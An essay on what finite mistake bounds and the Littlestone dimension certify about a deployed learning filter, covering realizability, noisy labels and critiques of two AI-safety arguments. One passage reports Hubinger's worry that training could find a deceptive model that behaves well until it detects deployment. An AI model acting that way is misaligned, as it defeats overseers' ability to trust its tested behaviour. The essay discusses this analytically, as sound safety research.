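# What a finite mistake bound certifies about a deployed AI predictor

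## What a mistake bound states and how one is proved

In machine-learning theory, online learning is the study of predictors that keep learning while in use, such as a junk-mail filter that adjusts whenever its owner moves a message out of the junk folder. Such a predictor has no separate training period, so theorists often judge it by how many wrong predictions it makes over its whole life. For some predictors, they can prove that this count never exceeds a fixed number M, called a mistake bound, however long the sequence of inputs is and whoever chooses it. The standard treatment is Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988), though he notes that Barzdin and Freivald had used essentially the same model in 1972.

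"At most ten errors, ever" sounds like a warranty. How much of one it is depends on the exact sentence that the theorists proved.

### The protocol and the definition

Learning happens in rounds, and each round finishes before the next begins:

1. An input arrives.
2. The learner predicts one of two labels.
3. Someone reveals the true label.
4. The learner updates.

Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Lecture 14*, gives the example of a forecaster who predicts every night whether it will rain and finds out the next day. Each input is first a test example and then a training example. Every wrong prediction counts as one mistake.

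A rule gives every input a label, and the class is the set of rules the learner considers (the literature calls these a "hypothesis" and a "hypothesis class"). A sequence is realizable if all its labels agree with one rule in the class. A learner has mistake bound M for a class if it makes at most M mistakes on every realizable sequence. Blum (2025) gives the same definition in *Lecture 12*.

The order of the quantifiers carries much of the meaning. In *Online Learning Criteria*, a page of definitions written for Lean (a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step), they stand like this:

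$$\exists\, L \quad \forall\, c \in C \quad \forall\, (x_1, \dots, x_T): \qquad \text{mistakes of } L \text{ on } x_1, \dots, x_T \text{ labelled by } c \;\le\; M.$$

A single learner L must make at most M mistakes for every rule c in the class C and every finite sequence of inputs of any length T, without knowing in advance which rule is correct. If the learner could be chosen after the rule, the claim would be empty, because for each rule there is a learner that always predicts what that rule predicts and never errs. M does not depend on T, so the same bound holds for a hundred inputs or a million.

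The definition does not involve probability. It assumes no input distribution and includes no confidence level or average over typical cases. A mistake bound therefore doesn't need the usual statistical assumption that inputs are i.i.d., meaning that each is drawn independently from one unchanging distribution.

Theorists describe the worst case as a game against an adversary. In the version in *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, a large Lean project on learning theory, the adversary picks each input after seeing the earlier predictions, and reveals each label after seeing the prediction for it. The only restriction is that the labels must be realizable, meaning that some rule in the class agrees with all of them. Against a deterministic learner (one that uses no randomness), the adversary gains nothing by waiting, because anyone who knows the algorithm can work out its predictions in advance.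 The adversary is a way to find the worst sequence, and the bound holds whether or not a real opponent exists, as long as the labels are realizable.

### Ten categories and ten mistakes

A hypothetical message filter will handle one million messages. Each message belongs to one of ten categories, and the messages in a category are either all harmful or all harmless, but the filter isn't given these labels in advance. A rule assigns "harmful" or "harmless" to each of the ten categories, so the class of possible rules contains 2^10 = 1,024 rules.

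The halving algorithm is the simplest learner with a good bound here. It keeps a list of the rules that no label has yet contradicted. For each message it predicts the label that most of those rules give, choosing either label in a tie, and when the true label arrives it strikes off every rule that got the message wrong. A run might start as follows, with ties going to "harmless":

| Message | Category | Rules on the list | Harmful / harmless | Prediction | True label | Rules left |
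|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1,024 | 512 / 512 | harmless | harmful | 512 |
| 2 | 3 | 512 | 512 / 0 | harmful | harmful | 512 |
| 3 | 7 | 512 | 256 / 256 | harmless | harmless | 256 |
| 4 | 1 | 256 | 128 / 128 | harmless | harmful | 128 |

The filter has made two mistakes, on messages 1 and 4. It will never again err on categories 1, 3 or 7, because all the surviving rules agree about them. At worst it errs once on each category, so at least 999,990 of the million predictions are correct.

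That argument depends on the categories, but Littlestone gives a short proof that works for any class with a finite number of rules, N.

- When the learner makes a mistake, the label it predicted was the majority's, so at least half of the rules on the list were wrong and come off it.
- After M mistakes, therefore, at most N/2^M rules remain.
- The correct rule agrees with every label, so it never comes off the list, and at least one rule always remains.
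- Hence 1 ≤ N/2^M, which rearranges to M ≤ log2 N.

With N = 1,024 this gives ten.

Two of these steps rest on assumptions that should be checked carefully in a real system. "The correct rule never comes off the list" assumes realizability. If the class contains no correct rule, the list can become empty and the proof fails. Striking rules off the list requires the true label, since a filter that never receives it after a mistake cannot discard the rules that caused the mistake. Correct predictions contribute nothing to the argument, and Littlestone points out that the same bound holds for a version that changes its list only after mistakes.

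No deterministic filter can guarantee fewer than ten mistakes. An adversary can send one message from each category and, after each prediction, declare the opposite label correct, which forces ten mistakes in ten messages. The sequence is still realizable, because the ten declared labels form a complete assignment and every complete assignment is among the 1,024 rules. Littlestone's general version is that if a class contains every possible labelling of some k inputs, an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make k mistakes.

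Ten is therefore exact for this class. In the literature, though, any number at or above the learner's worst case counts as a mistake bound, so a supplier who quoted twelve would also be telling the truth.

### The Littlestone dimension

The bound from counting rules can be higher than the number of mistakes the halving algorithm can make. Suppose the filter's operator knows that exactly one of the ten categories is harmful. Then there are ten rules, and log2 10 is about 3.3, so the halving proof allows three mistakes. But the algorithm will make at most one, because it predicts "harmless" while most surviving rules do, and the first message from the harmful category eliminates every rule except the correct one. (If two rules remain, a tie can cause the one mistake earlier, which also leaves only the correct rule.) This is a small version of an example of Littlestone's. He also constructs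 a class of nine rules on which the halving algorithm can make three mistakes while a better learner never makes more than two.

The exact number is the most times an adversary can contradict the learner while at least one rule in the class still agrees with every label given. A mistake tree represents the adversary's plan. Each node of the tree holds an input and has two branches below it, one for each label. Along every path from top to bottom, at least one rule in the class must agree with all the labels. The adversary presents the input at the top, waits for the prediction, declares the other label, follows that branch and repeats. If every path has length d, the plan forces d mistakes.

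For the original filter, the tree has category 1 at the top, category 2 at both nodes below it, and so on through ten levels, ending in 1,024 paths with one rule each. If exactly one category is harmful, the tree stops after one level, because once the adversary labels a category harmful, only one rule is left and the learner can follow it.

The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of its deepest complete mistake tree, where "complete" means that all paths are equally long. Such a tree of depth d has 2^d paths, and each path needs a different rule, so a class of N rules has dimension at most log2 N. Littlestone proved in 1988 that, for finite classes, this dimension equals the smallest mistake bound that any deterministic learner can achieve in the realizable case. The result also holds for infinite classes.

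The adversary's walk down the tree proves one half of the theorem. Littlestone proved the other half by changing one step of the halving algorithm. His standard optimal algorithm keeps the same list of rules, but it predicts the label whose rules can support the deeper mistake tree, rather than the label that more rules predict. Suppose the rules on the list have dimension d. The rules for each label cannot both support a tree of depth d, because joining those two trees under the new input would make a tree of depth d + 1. So a wrong prediction always leaves rules of dimension at most d − 1. After d mistakes the dimension is zero, so only one rule remains and the algorithm makes no more mistakes.

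The word "deterministic" is needed because a learner that tosses coins can have a lower expected number of mistakes. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, proved a corresponding theorem for such learners, with a dimension equal to half the largest average depth of a tree. This dimension is five for the ten-category filter, and a filter that tosses a fair coin on each new category makes five mistakes on average over the ten. It can still make ten in an unlucky run, so an assessor who sees a bound of five for this class should ask whether it applies only to the expected number of mistakes.

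### A simple class with no finite bound

Now suppose the filter receives a risk score between 0 and 1 instead of a category, and the correct rule is "harmful at or above some cut-off". No learner has a finite mistake bound for this class of rules, even though a single number defines each rule.

The adversary starts with a score of 0.5. If the filter predicts "harmful", the adversary declares the message harmless, which puts the cut-off above 0.5, and sends 0.75 next. If the filter now predicts "harmless", the adversary declares the message harmful, which puts the cut-off between 0.5 and 0.75, and sends 0.625 next. In each round, the filter makes a mistake and the interval in which the cut-off can lie halves. The interval never vanishes, so there is always a cut-off that agrees with everything declared so far. The adversary can therefore force M + 1 mistakes for any finite M.

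The bisection has to end if the possible cut-offs lie on a grid. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) restates the known result that a chain of c possible cut-offs has Littlestone dimension log2 c, rounded down. The dimension is ten for 1,024 cut-offs, the same as for the ten categories, and 19 for a million. Rounding the scores can therefore turn an infinite bound into a small one, provided that the true labels follow the rounded scores.

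The size of an infinite class is therefore a poor guide to its mistake bound. Bun, Livni and Moran (2021), in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, list natural infinite classes with finite Littlestone dimension. One is the class of affine subspaces (points, lines, planes and so on) of dimension at most d, which has Littlestone dimension d. They also say that the dimension may be unbounded for halfspaces, which are linear classifiers that compare a weighted sum of an input's features with a cut-off. Real filters are commonly designed this way. A supplier who quotes a finite bound for one with real-valued features must be relying on some further assumption, which the assessor should ask to see.

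### Three senses of "certified"

A supplier who calls a mistake bound certified could mean that someone has proved the theorem, that the deployed software implements the learner in the theorem, or that the deployment meets the theorem's assumptions. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence, and a supplier can easily present evidence for one as if it covered all three.

The halving proof fits in a paragraph, and Littlestone's theorem has a machine-checked proof. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* contains 354 theorems in Lean, none resting on an unproved step. In *Online Learning Characterization Theorems*, it proves that a class has a finite mistake bound exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite, and that for any nonempty class the best bound equals the dimension. AI-driven search, guided by people, found the proofs, but this does not weaken them because Lean checks each step regardless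 of its source. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), who formalised a neighbouring part of learning theory in *AI4SLT*, report that the work exposed implicit assumptions and missing details in standard textbooks.

But Lean checks only formal statements, and the explanatory text that accompanies the same *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* contains two errors. It gives the Littlestone dimension of halfspaces in d-dimensional space as d, but Bun and colleagues say it may be unbounded. Its formula for cut-offs on a grid rounds the logarithm up, which gives nine rules a dimension of four. That dimension would require at least sixteen rules, one for each path through a tree of depth four. Neither error affects the checked theorems, but a reader who assumes that the badge on the project's front page covers the explanatory text would accept two wrong values.

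Sometimes the formally verified part is also narrower than a summary would suggest. Daga and Ramu used Lean to verify exact Littlestone dimensions for rules built from intervals. They state that the link between the dimension and actual mistakes lies outside the formal proof, that "no learner is formalised", and that a reader has to compare the formal definitions with the intended ones by eye. Calling the result a "machine-checked mistake bound" would overstate it, and Daga and Ramu do not claim to have one.

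Someone has to check the code to know whether the deployed software is the learner in the proof. In *Online Learning Criteria*, even the function that runs a learner and counts its mistakes is tagged "noncomputable", so Lean does not produce an executable program from it. The best learner in theory may also be too slow to deploy. *Simple online learning with consistent oracle* (2023) notes that the standard algorithm achieves the optimal bound but is not necessarily time-efficient, since it has to compare the dimensions of two sets of rules at every input. If it is too slow, engineers will use a faster algorithm, which needs its own bound. Occasionally one exists, as it does for Winnow, the efficient algorithm that most of Littlestone's paper concerns. Winnow learns rules of the form "harmful if the message contains any of these k words" out of a vocabulary of n. With suitable settings, it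 makes at most 2k log2 n + 2 mistakes, which is 134 for five words out of 10,000.

The ten-category filter doesn't need to store 1,024 rules, because a table with one remembered label for each category makes the same predictions. This equivalence is easy to prove, but an implementation can easily break it. If the table loses its entries whenever the server restarts, the filter can make ten new mistakes after every restart, or 3,650 in a year if it restarts daily. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the learner remembers the labels it has seen.

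The deployment's assumptions are facts about messages, people and procedures, and no proof about mathematics or code can establish them. An assessor who receives a Lean file can accept the theorem and should then ask four questions about the system, of which the first two decide whether the bound applies at all:

1. Does some rule in the class agree with every true label? The ten-category bound fails if even one category turns out to be harmful on some days and harmless on others. A very large class makes a correct rule more likely, usually at the price of a larger M.
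2. Does the true label reach the learner after every prediction, and does the learner use it? A frozen predictor, which no longer updates once deployed, can repeat the same mistake on every message in a category.
3. When can the mistakes fall? Littlestone himself warns that the bound cannot show how early they will come, so a clean first half-million messages may leave all ten outstanding.
4. What can M mistakes cost? The theorem counts a harmless newsletter in quarantine and a harmful message delivered to its target as one mistake each.

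## Is a correct rule in the class?

The ten-category filter's mistake bound of ten holds only if the sequence of messages is realizable. For a real task, this means the input determines the label, the rule connecting them stays the same throughout the deployment, and the class contains this rule.

A rule can be correct only if its input contains enough information to determine the right label. The filter sees only a message's category, so if category 4 contains both real and fake invoices, no rule over categories can label them all correctly, and more learning won't help. Inconsistent reviewers cause the same problem, since one may label a message harmful when another would have passed it.

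The correct rule also has to stay the same over time. It changes when the operator revises its policy on what counts as harmful, or when fraudsters notice that category 7 always gets through and start writing messages that fall into it. Unlike these fraudsters, the adversary in the theorem can't change a category's correct label; it can only choose which messages to send.

The correct rule can lie outside the class even if it is fixed and depends only on the category. If the operator assumed that exactly one category is harmful but two are, none of its ten rules is correct. *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (Geneson, Li and Tang, 2025) gives a more realistic example, a neural network that predicts clicks on advertisements. Engineers choose the network's layout beforehand and can then adjust only its numerical parameters, and no setting fits the click data perfectly. When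 no rule in the class agrees with all the labels, this is usually called misspecification.

### What the log of a deployment can refute

An eleventh mistake proves that at least one of the theorem's assumptions is false, though it doesn't identify which one.

The log of messages and labels helps narrow down the cause. A correctly built filter repeats the label it remembers for each category, so it can make an eleventh mistake only when a category it has seen before receives a different label. If the log contains two different labels for the same category, either the class has no correct rule or someone recorded a wrong label. If the filter has made eleven mistakes and every category in the log has only one label, the fault is in the software or in the delivery of the labels. For example, a table that loses its entries when the server restarts would produce this pattern.

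The operator can search the log for contradictory labels before the eleventh mistake. In the run shown earlier, the filter had made two mistakes after four messages and had learned that category 3 is harmful. If the fifth message also comes from category 3 but is labelled "harmless", no rule in the class fits the log, and the operator can know this at the third mistake. This search is a simple version of a weak consistency oracle, which *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls in Online and Transductive Online Learning* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2025) defines as a procedure that takes a list of labelled inputs and returns only "realizable" or "not realizable".

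Making ten or fewer mistakes does not prove that the assumptions hold. Fraudsters might start using category 7 at message 900,000, and until then the log would look the same as if they never did. A filter that always predicts "harmless" because of a bug makes only six mistakes if only six harmful messages arrive. A log with no contradictions shows only that the sequence has been realizable so far, but the bound is supposed to cover future messages too. A complete log of true labels can settle whether the whole sequence was realizable, but only after the last message, when the operator can count the mistakes and no longer needs a bound.

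A long log with no mistakes can still be good statistical evidence if later messages resemble earlier ones. But that is an assumption about where the messages come from, and a mistake bound is appealing mainly because it doesn't need one.

### The price of a safer assumption

The operator can make the class more likely to contain a correct rule by enlarging it. If the policy may change, the operator can add the month to the filter's input and let each category's label change from month to month. If harm depends on the sender, the operator can add the sender to the input. Each addition also raises the halving algorithm's mistake bound, which is log2 N, where N is the number of rules in the class.

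| What the class allows | Number of rules | Halving bound | Share of a million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one harmful category | 10 | 3 | 0.0003% |
| Any labelling of the ten categories | 2^10 | 10 | 0.001% |
| A new labelling every month for a year | 2^120 | 120 | 0.012% |
| A separate label for each category from each of 50,000 senders | 2^500,000 | 500,000 | 50% |
| Any network with one billion 16-bit parameters | at most 2^(16 billion) | 16 billion | more than 100% |

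Expanding the class to allow for monthly changes raises the mistake bound only slightly, but allowing for senders raises it so much that the guarantee is no better than the average result of tossing a coin.

The last row comes from counting bits. One billion parameters of 16 bits each take up 16 billion bits, which have 2^(16 billion) possible settings and so give at most that many different rules. The halving bound is then 16 billion mistakes, which guarantees nothing for a filter that will handle one million messages. It would amount to an error rate of 1% only after 1.6 trillion messages. A halving bound of 10,000 mistakes, or 1% of a million messages, allows at most 2^10,000 rules, which is enough for a network of 625 such parameters.

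A better learner might have a smaller bound than halving for the same network, because many settings are redundant. But if the network can produce every possible labelling of some set of one million messages, then by Littlestone's argument an adversary can force any deterministic learner to err on all of them. No labels on those messages could refute realizability, the assumption that a correct rule is in the class, because any labels would fit some rule. The operator can therefore safely assume realizability for those messages, but the bound can't rule out a mistake on every one.

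Weighting the rules makes the trade less severe. Before deployment, the designer divides a total weight of 1 among the rules, giving more to those that seem likelier, and the learner predicts the label with the greater surviving weight. The halving proof carries over, with weight in place of the number of rules. If the correct rule started with weight p, then

$$p \le 2^{-M}, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad M \le \log_2 (1/p).$$

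The operator could give half the weight to the 1,024 fixed labellings and half to the 2^120 monthly ones, dividing each half equally. The filter would then make at most 11 mistakes if the labels never change and at most 121 if they change monthly. Allowing for monthly changes therefore raises the maximum by one mistake when the labels never change. The same method won't help with the billion-parameter network unless the designer can say beforehand which tiny fraction of its settings is likely to be correct.

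### When the learner cannot list the rules

Halving is impossible to run on the network because it would have to evaluate every surviving rule on every message, and there could be up to 2^(16 billion) rules at the start, a number with about 4.8 billion digits. The network also has no equivalent of the ten-category filter's table of remembered labels, because each parameter can affect the prediction for every message.

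Engineers instead keep a single setting of the parameters and adjust it a little at a time. This is a different learner from halving, so even the useless bound of 16 billion mistakes does not apply to it. A supplier who counts the bits in a trained network gets a bound only for the halving learner, which nobody could build.

Several recent papers study what a learner with limited resources can achieve. Geneson and colleagues cap the number of arithmetic operations in each round. They took the idea from a US executive order, since rescinded, that set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. They prove that a learner with a finite mistake bound needs, in some rounds, at least as many operations as it takes to compute the hardest rule in the class. For any finite class, and for several families of neural networks, that many operations is also enough.

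This is less encouraging for large networks than it sounds, because the cap applies only to the calculation of each prediction. The learner may switch to a different calculation between rounds, and the time needed to find one doesn't count toward the cap. The number of mistakes can also be enormous, even though it is finite. A learner that uses one rule until it errs and then switches to another that fits the labels so far stays within the cap, but it could make N − 1 mistakes.

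Attias and colleagues restrict the learner differently. It knows only the Littlestone dimension d of the class, but it can submit labelled examples to an oracle that returns a rule from the class that fits them, if one exists. This is an idealised version of training, in which an engineer supplies data and receives a fitted network. They prove that for some classes, the expected number of mistakes any such learner makes grows in proportion to 2^d, even with an arbitrarily large finite number of queries. A learner that knew the class could limit its mistakes to d.

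The proof uses 2^d inputs in nested regions whose positions are random. The learner cannot learn anything about later regions from a finite number of queries, so each prediction is no better than a coin toss. For d = 10, the learner is expected to make about 512 mistakes, while one with full knowledge of the class could make at most ten. This result does not apply to the ten-category filter, because its designer can write down the class. A supplier who trains by fitting examples and quotes the Littlestone dimension as M has to explain how the learner uses more than the fitted rules.

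The exponential penalty disappears if the learner sees all the inputs in advance, as it might with a backlog of unread messages. Attias and colleagues show that it can then match the best bound available to a learner that knows the class, using on the order of T^(v+1) realizability queries, where T is the number of inputs and v is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible labelling. This count is polynomial in T for a fixed v, so the procedure is efficient in theory, but a million messages and a VC dimension of ten would require about 10^66 queries, far too many to run in practice.

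### How hard it is to find the best bound

No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes than the Littlestone dimension of the class, so an assessor might compute that number directly, without analysing a learner. This takes a line of algebra for some classes, but in general it is hard, even when the class is given in full as a table with a row for each input, a column for each rule and a 0 or 1 in each cell.

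Frances and Litman first proved in 1998 that computing the Littlestone dimension is hard. Manurangsi (2022) reports in *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique* that the problem is LOGNP-hard, which means an efficient method for it would yield efficient methods for a family of problems that have no known efficient method.

Approximation is hard too. Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017), in *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension*, proved that there is a constant ε > 0 such that approximating the dimension to within a factor of 1 − ε requires time

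$$n^{\log^{1-o(1)} n},$$

where n measures the size of the input. This grows faster than any polynomial in n, though more slowly than an exponential. The proof depends on the randomized exponential time hypothesis, an unproved but widely used conjecture that certain logical puzzles take exponential time to solve, even for algorithms that toss coins. Manurangsi later strengthened the result, and Attias and colleagues summarise the position as intractability within any constant factor.

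These worst-case theorems rule out a fast method that works for every table, but they leave open how hard any particular table is. The dimensions of the ten-category class and of cut-offs on a grid, for example, took no computing to find. The dimension also never exceeds log2 N, so counting the table's columns is enough to get a valid mistake bound. On a table of manageable size, halving is a practical algorithm because it can check every column in every round. But it may be infeasible to compute how far log2 N lies above the best possible bound.

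This is a mild limitation for an assessor. A supplier can prove that M is a valid bound by counting the rules in the class or by analysing a particular learner. The stronger claim that M is optimal may be impossible to check in reasonable time if the class is unusual.

### Does this make language models unpredictable?

*Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) uses the same theorems to argue for a much stronger conclusion, that nobody can efficiently predict how many mistakes a language model will make when it answers a request it should handle safely.

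Spelda and Stritecky treat each possible response as a rule. The rule takes a token (a word or word fragment) as input and labels it 1 if the response contains it. As the model writes, it predicts whether each candidate token belongs in the safest response, and each wrong prediction is a mistake. They assume that the setting is realizable because developers trained the model to give the safe response. By Littlestone's theorem, the best mistake bound is then the Littlestone dimension of the class of safe responses. No polynomial-time algorithm can approximate that dimension, so they conclude that the model's alignment is unpredictable.

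They see an advantage in this, which they call safety symmetry. Attackers can't compute the dimension either, so they can't break the model's safeguards in a predictable way.

Hardness in the worst case doesn't imply hardness for this model. Spelda and Stritecky obtain a hard class by supposing that the construction in Manurangsi and Rubinstein's proof generates the safe responses, but they give no evidence that safety training produces classes like that. Even for a hard class, someone who only wants a ceiling on mistakes can use log2 N instead of the exact dimension. In their setting, the user has access to a table of tokens and safe responses. If the table lists a million responses, the dimension is at most 19, and each doubling of the list adds at most one.

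Knowing the exact dimension also wouldn't predict what a language model does. The dimension is the number of mistakes the optimal algorithm makes in the worst case, and no one has shown that a language model runs that algorithm. Other learners can do much worse in the worst case, though any learner can do much better on an ordinary request. Testers can forecast how often a model will answer badly by sampling its answers, which Spelda and Stritecky themselves support.

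Their demonstration doesn't show that a correct rule is in the class. They asked GPT-4o what the hardness of the Littlestone dimension teaches us, and treated a sentence attributed to Manurangsi and Rubinstein as the safe answer: no efficient learner can commit to a concrete mistake bound. They counted 13 tokens in the sentence, so they assigned it a mistake bound of 13. But a single response has no mistake tree of depth 13. Such a tree needs 2^13 = 8,192 different rules, which they don't provide. When they attached the 2017 paper to the request, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash both began their replies with the expected sentence, which shows that the models could find a sentence in a document.

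One of the paper's examples even counts against its argument. The prompt gave GPT-4o a hint that the paper considers false: an efficient learner *can* commit to a concrete bound. The model replied that committing to a bound doesn't require knowing the Littlestone dimension, and the paper labels this reply unaligned. For a class written out as a table, the reply's main claim is correct, because Halving runs in time proportional to the size of the table in each round and commits to a bound of log2 N mistakes.

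The supposed protection against attackers is weaker still. An attacker needs only one harmful answer and doesn't need a mistake bound. Cipher designers look for problems that are hard on nearly every instance, because a problem that is hard only in the worst case may be easy on the instance an attacker faces. Spelda and Stritecky accept that attacks remain possible and claim only that aiming them precisely at the preferred safe responses is hard.

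The most important step for judging a mistake bound is the early assumption of realizability, which says that the class contains a correct rule. Saying that developers trained a model to respond safely describes their aim, but an assessor wants to know whether they achieved it.

### Can anyone assume realizability for advanced AI?

Alignment researchers argued about this in 2021, after Michael Cohen published a theorem about a system that learns to imitate a person. The system keeps many models of the person and asks for help when plausible ones disagree. Cohen's post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), assumes a weighted form of realizability, in which the true model of the person must start with positive weight.

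Realizability is usually hard to defend for a system that has to model the whole world, because the world contains the system, so a complete model would have to include the system itself. Cohen answers that an imitator only has to model a person, and "the imitator can just be bigger than the demonstrator that it's modeling". He adds that even modeling the whole world would pose no great problem in theory, because the system could model the world outside its computer, on the condition that the computer keeps working.

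Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, disagreed three months later in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). Cohen's method can use only a limited number of models at a time, such as the hundred with the greatest weight, so the correct model must always stay among them. Demski thinks this is unrealistic because a wrong model can always predict well by luck for a while. He also estimates how many models the system would need to include an exact copy of his brain. Assuming only 100 neurons with ten configurations each, which he considers very conservative, he gets 10^100 models, so the method would need 10^100 times the processing power of a human brain.

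With 10^100 rules, the bound is only about 332 mistakes, the base-2 logarithm of 10^100. Demski's estimate is an objection to the amount of computation required. In a comment under Cohen's post, Paul Christiano guessed that the correct model of a person would start with a weight below 2^(−10^14). By the weighted formula, the guarantee would then be no better than 10^14 mistakes. That is too many for the bound to be useful, because a person who made one decision every second would take about three million years to make that many decisions.

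In the same comments, Vanessa Kosoy and Evan Hubinger disagreed about a version for neural networks. Kosoy proposed training a predictor on artificial worlds drawn at random from a fixed distribution. If the real world counts as one more draw, the predictor can't tell deployment from training, so a good record in training should carry over. Hubinger replied that any competitive system would read text from the internet, and could learn from it what year it is and infer that training was over. Kosoy answered that this was an objection to realizability, which Cohen's theorem also depends on. Hubinger also argued that, even if the class contains a correct model, training settles on whichever model is easiest to find. He called the correct model "cold comfort" if training instead finds a deceptive one that behaves well until deployment.

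Hubinger's second objection applies to the way engineers train networks, but not to halving, which checks every rule and so can't miss the correct one. Cohen is right that a class can be made large enough to contain a model of a person, but his argument gives no reason to expect a useful M for such a class. Demski has the better case for a task as complicated as imitating a person. The assumption that the class contains a correct rule is far easier to defend for a narrow task whose rules someone can write down, such as sorting messages into ten categories under a fixed policy.

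## What happens when no rule in the class is correct

Even under a fixed policy with ten clear categories, a reviewer will sometimes click the wrong button. The labels may then fit none of the filter's 1,024 rules, in which case the proof that the filter makes at most ten mistakes no longer applies. The filter's behavior then depends on details of the program that the proof doesn't specify.

### One wrong label

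Suppose category 5 is harmless and makes up 20% of the traffic, but a reviewer labels its first message "harmful". The halving algorithm then handles the first two messages from category 5 like this:

| Message from category 5 | Rules on the list | Prediction | Label received | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,024 | harmless (tie) | harmful (wrong) | 512 |
| Second | 512 | harmful | harmless (right) | 0 |

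The wrong label removes every rule that calls category 5 harmless, including the correct one. The other 512 rules all call it harmful, so the next correct label for category 5 removes them too. If the wrong label had come after a correct one for that category, it would have removed all the remaining rules.

Halving makes no prediction from an empty list, so the programmer has to decide what to do when no rules are left. One natural choice is to skip any update that would empty the list. The filter then keeps the 512 rules that call category 5 harmful and quarantines every later message in that category, making about 200,000 mistakes in a million messages. A table that always stores the latest label for each category makes only one more mistake on category 5 and is then right again.

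These two programs make identical predictions on every realizable sequence, so the halving proof applies to both, and no test with clean labels can distinguish them. An assessor has to ask what the program does when the labels contradict every rule in the class.

### Labels that no fixed rule can match

If category 4 contains both real and fake invoices, correcting the reviewer's errors won't help. An adversary can send a real invoice whenever the filter predicts "harmful" and a fake one whenever it predicts "harmless". Every prediction is then wrong, so no finite M holds for any learner that sees only the category.

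Ordinary traffic is less adversarial, but the number of mistakes still has no upper limit. If category 4 is 10% of the traffic and 30% of its messages are fake, the best fixed rule labels the category harmless and makes about 30,000 mistakes in a million messages and about 300,000 in ten million.

A rule that changes over time has the same effect. If category 7 switches between harmless and harmful each time the filter has learned its current label, the filter makes at least one mistake per switch, and the theorem does not limit the number of switches.

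### Weighing the rules instead of discarding them

Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, repaired the halving algorithm by lowering a rule's influence when a label contradicts it, so that "no single inconsistency can eliminate a function". Every rule starts with a weight of 1. As in weighted halving, the learner predicts the label with the greater total weight, but when a rule is wrong, the learner halves its weight instead of eliminating the rule.

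*On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning* (Blum, 1998) gives a short proof of a mistake bound for this version. Let N be the number of rules and k the number of labels that contradict the best rule.

- The total weight starts at N.
- When the learner makes a mistake, the rules that were wrong hold at least half of the total weight. Halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total, so after M mistakes the total is at most N(3/4)^M.
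- The best rule loses half its weight k times and ends with 2^(−k).
- The total can't be smaller than the weight of one rule, so

$$2^{-k} \le N\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{M}, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad M \le \frac{k+\log_2 N}{\log_2 (4/3)} \approx 2.41\,(k+\log_2 N).$$

If reviewers mislabel 1% of a million messages, k is at most 10,000, and the filter makes at most about 24,100 mistakes. This bound is far higher than ten, but far lower than the 200,000 mistakes that a single wrong label could cause. Allowing for wrong labels raises the bound even when every label is right, because with k = 0 the formula gives 24 instead of ten.

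The bound also no longer holds "however long the sequence is". If 1% of labels are wrong indefinitely, k and M both grow with the traffic. A supplier who quotes 24,100 is assuming a number of wrong labels that nobody can know before the deployment ends.

A gentler penalty reduces the factor of 2.41. Littlestone and Warmuth let the learner multiply a wrong rule's weight by any fixed number β between 0 and 1 (at β = 0 the algorithm is halving). With β = 0.95, their formula gives a bound of about 20,500 mistakes for k = 10,000, but 273 for k = 0. The bound of 20,500 is close to the best a deterministic learner can do with a general pool of 1,024 predictors. Filmus and colleagues give the approximate optimum as 2k + 2√(k ln N) when k is large compared with ln N, which is also about 20,500 here.

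No deterministic learner can get the factor below two, even when the class contains only two rules, "always harmful" and "always harmless". If an adversary contradicts every prediction for 2k + 1 messages, the learner makes 2k + 1 mistakes, while the better rule makes at most k. Any deterministic guarantee is therefore useless once the best rule errs on a quarter of the messages, because tossing a coin would do as well on average.

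A learner that randomizes can avoid the doubling, provided that nobody chooses the label after seeing its prediction. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz (2009), in *Agnostic Online Learning*, prove that if k is known in advance, the expected number of mistakes can be kept to

$$k+\sqrt{2k\ln N}+\ln N$$

for a finite class. For the filter with k = 10,000, this is about 10,400.

These formulas depend on the number of rules, so they give no useful bound for infinite classes. Filmus and colleagues replaced that number with the Littlestone dimension d. They changed the mistake tree so that each path needs a rule that agrees with all but k of its labels, and proved that the best deterministic mistake bound is exactly the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind. This bound equals 2k plus a term proportional to d and another of order at most √(kd). The best expected number of mistakes for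 a randomized learner is k plus terms of order √(kd) and d.

If the learner updates the weights after every message, weighted majority on the ten-category filter predicts whichever label has been more common in the message's own category, because the weights for the other nine categories cancel out. The filter therefore needs only two counters per category instead of 1,024 weights. By a direct count, it makes at most 2k + 10 mistakes, and an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make that many.

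| Learner and guarantee | No contradicting labels | 10,000 (1%) | 100,000 (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 10 | none | none |
| Weighted majority, β = 0.5, general formula | 24 | 24,100 | 241,000 |
| Weighted majority, β = 0.95, general formula | 273 | 20,500 | 203,000 |
| Two counters per category | 10 | 20,010 | 200,010 |
| Randomized learner, expected mistakes | 7 | 10,400 | 101,000 |

### A small gap in the class can contradict many labels

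Counting contradictions by message can make a small fault in the class look very large. Suppose the operator uses the ten rules that each name one harmful category, but categories 1 and 3 are both harmful and each makes up 10% of the traffic. The best rule misses one of them, so k is 100,000 and the weighted majority bound is about 241,000.

Geneson and colleagues also study a model that counts exceptions by input. They assume that the true labels follow a fixed function, and that some rule in the class differs from that function on at most η inputs. Here η is one, because the best rule is wrong about one category, no matter how many messages arrive in it.

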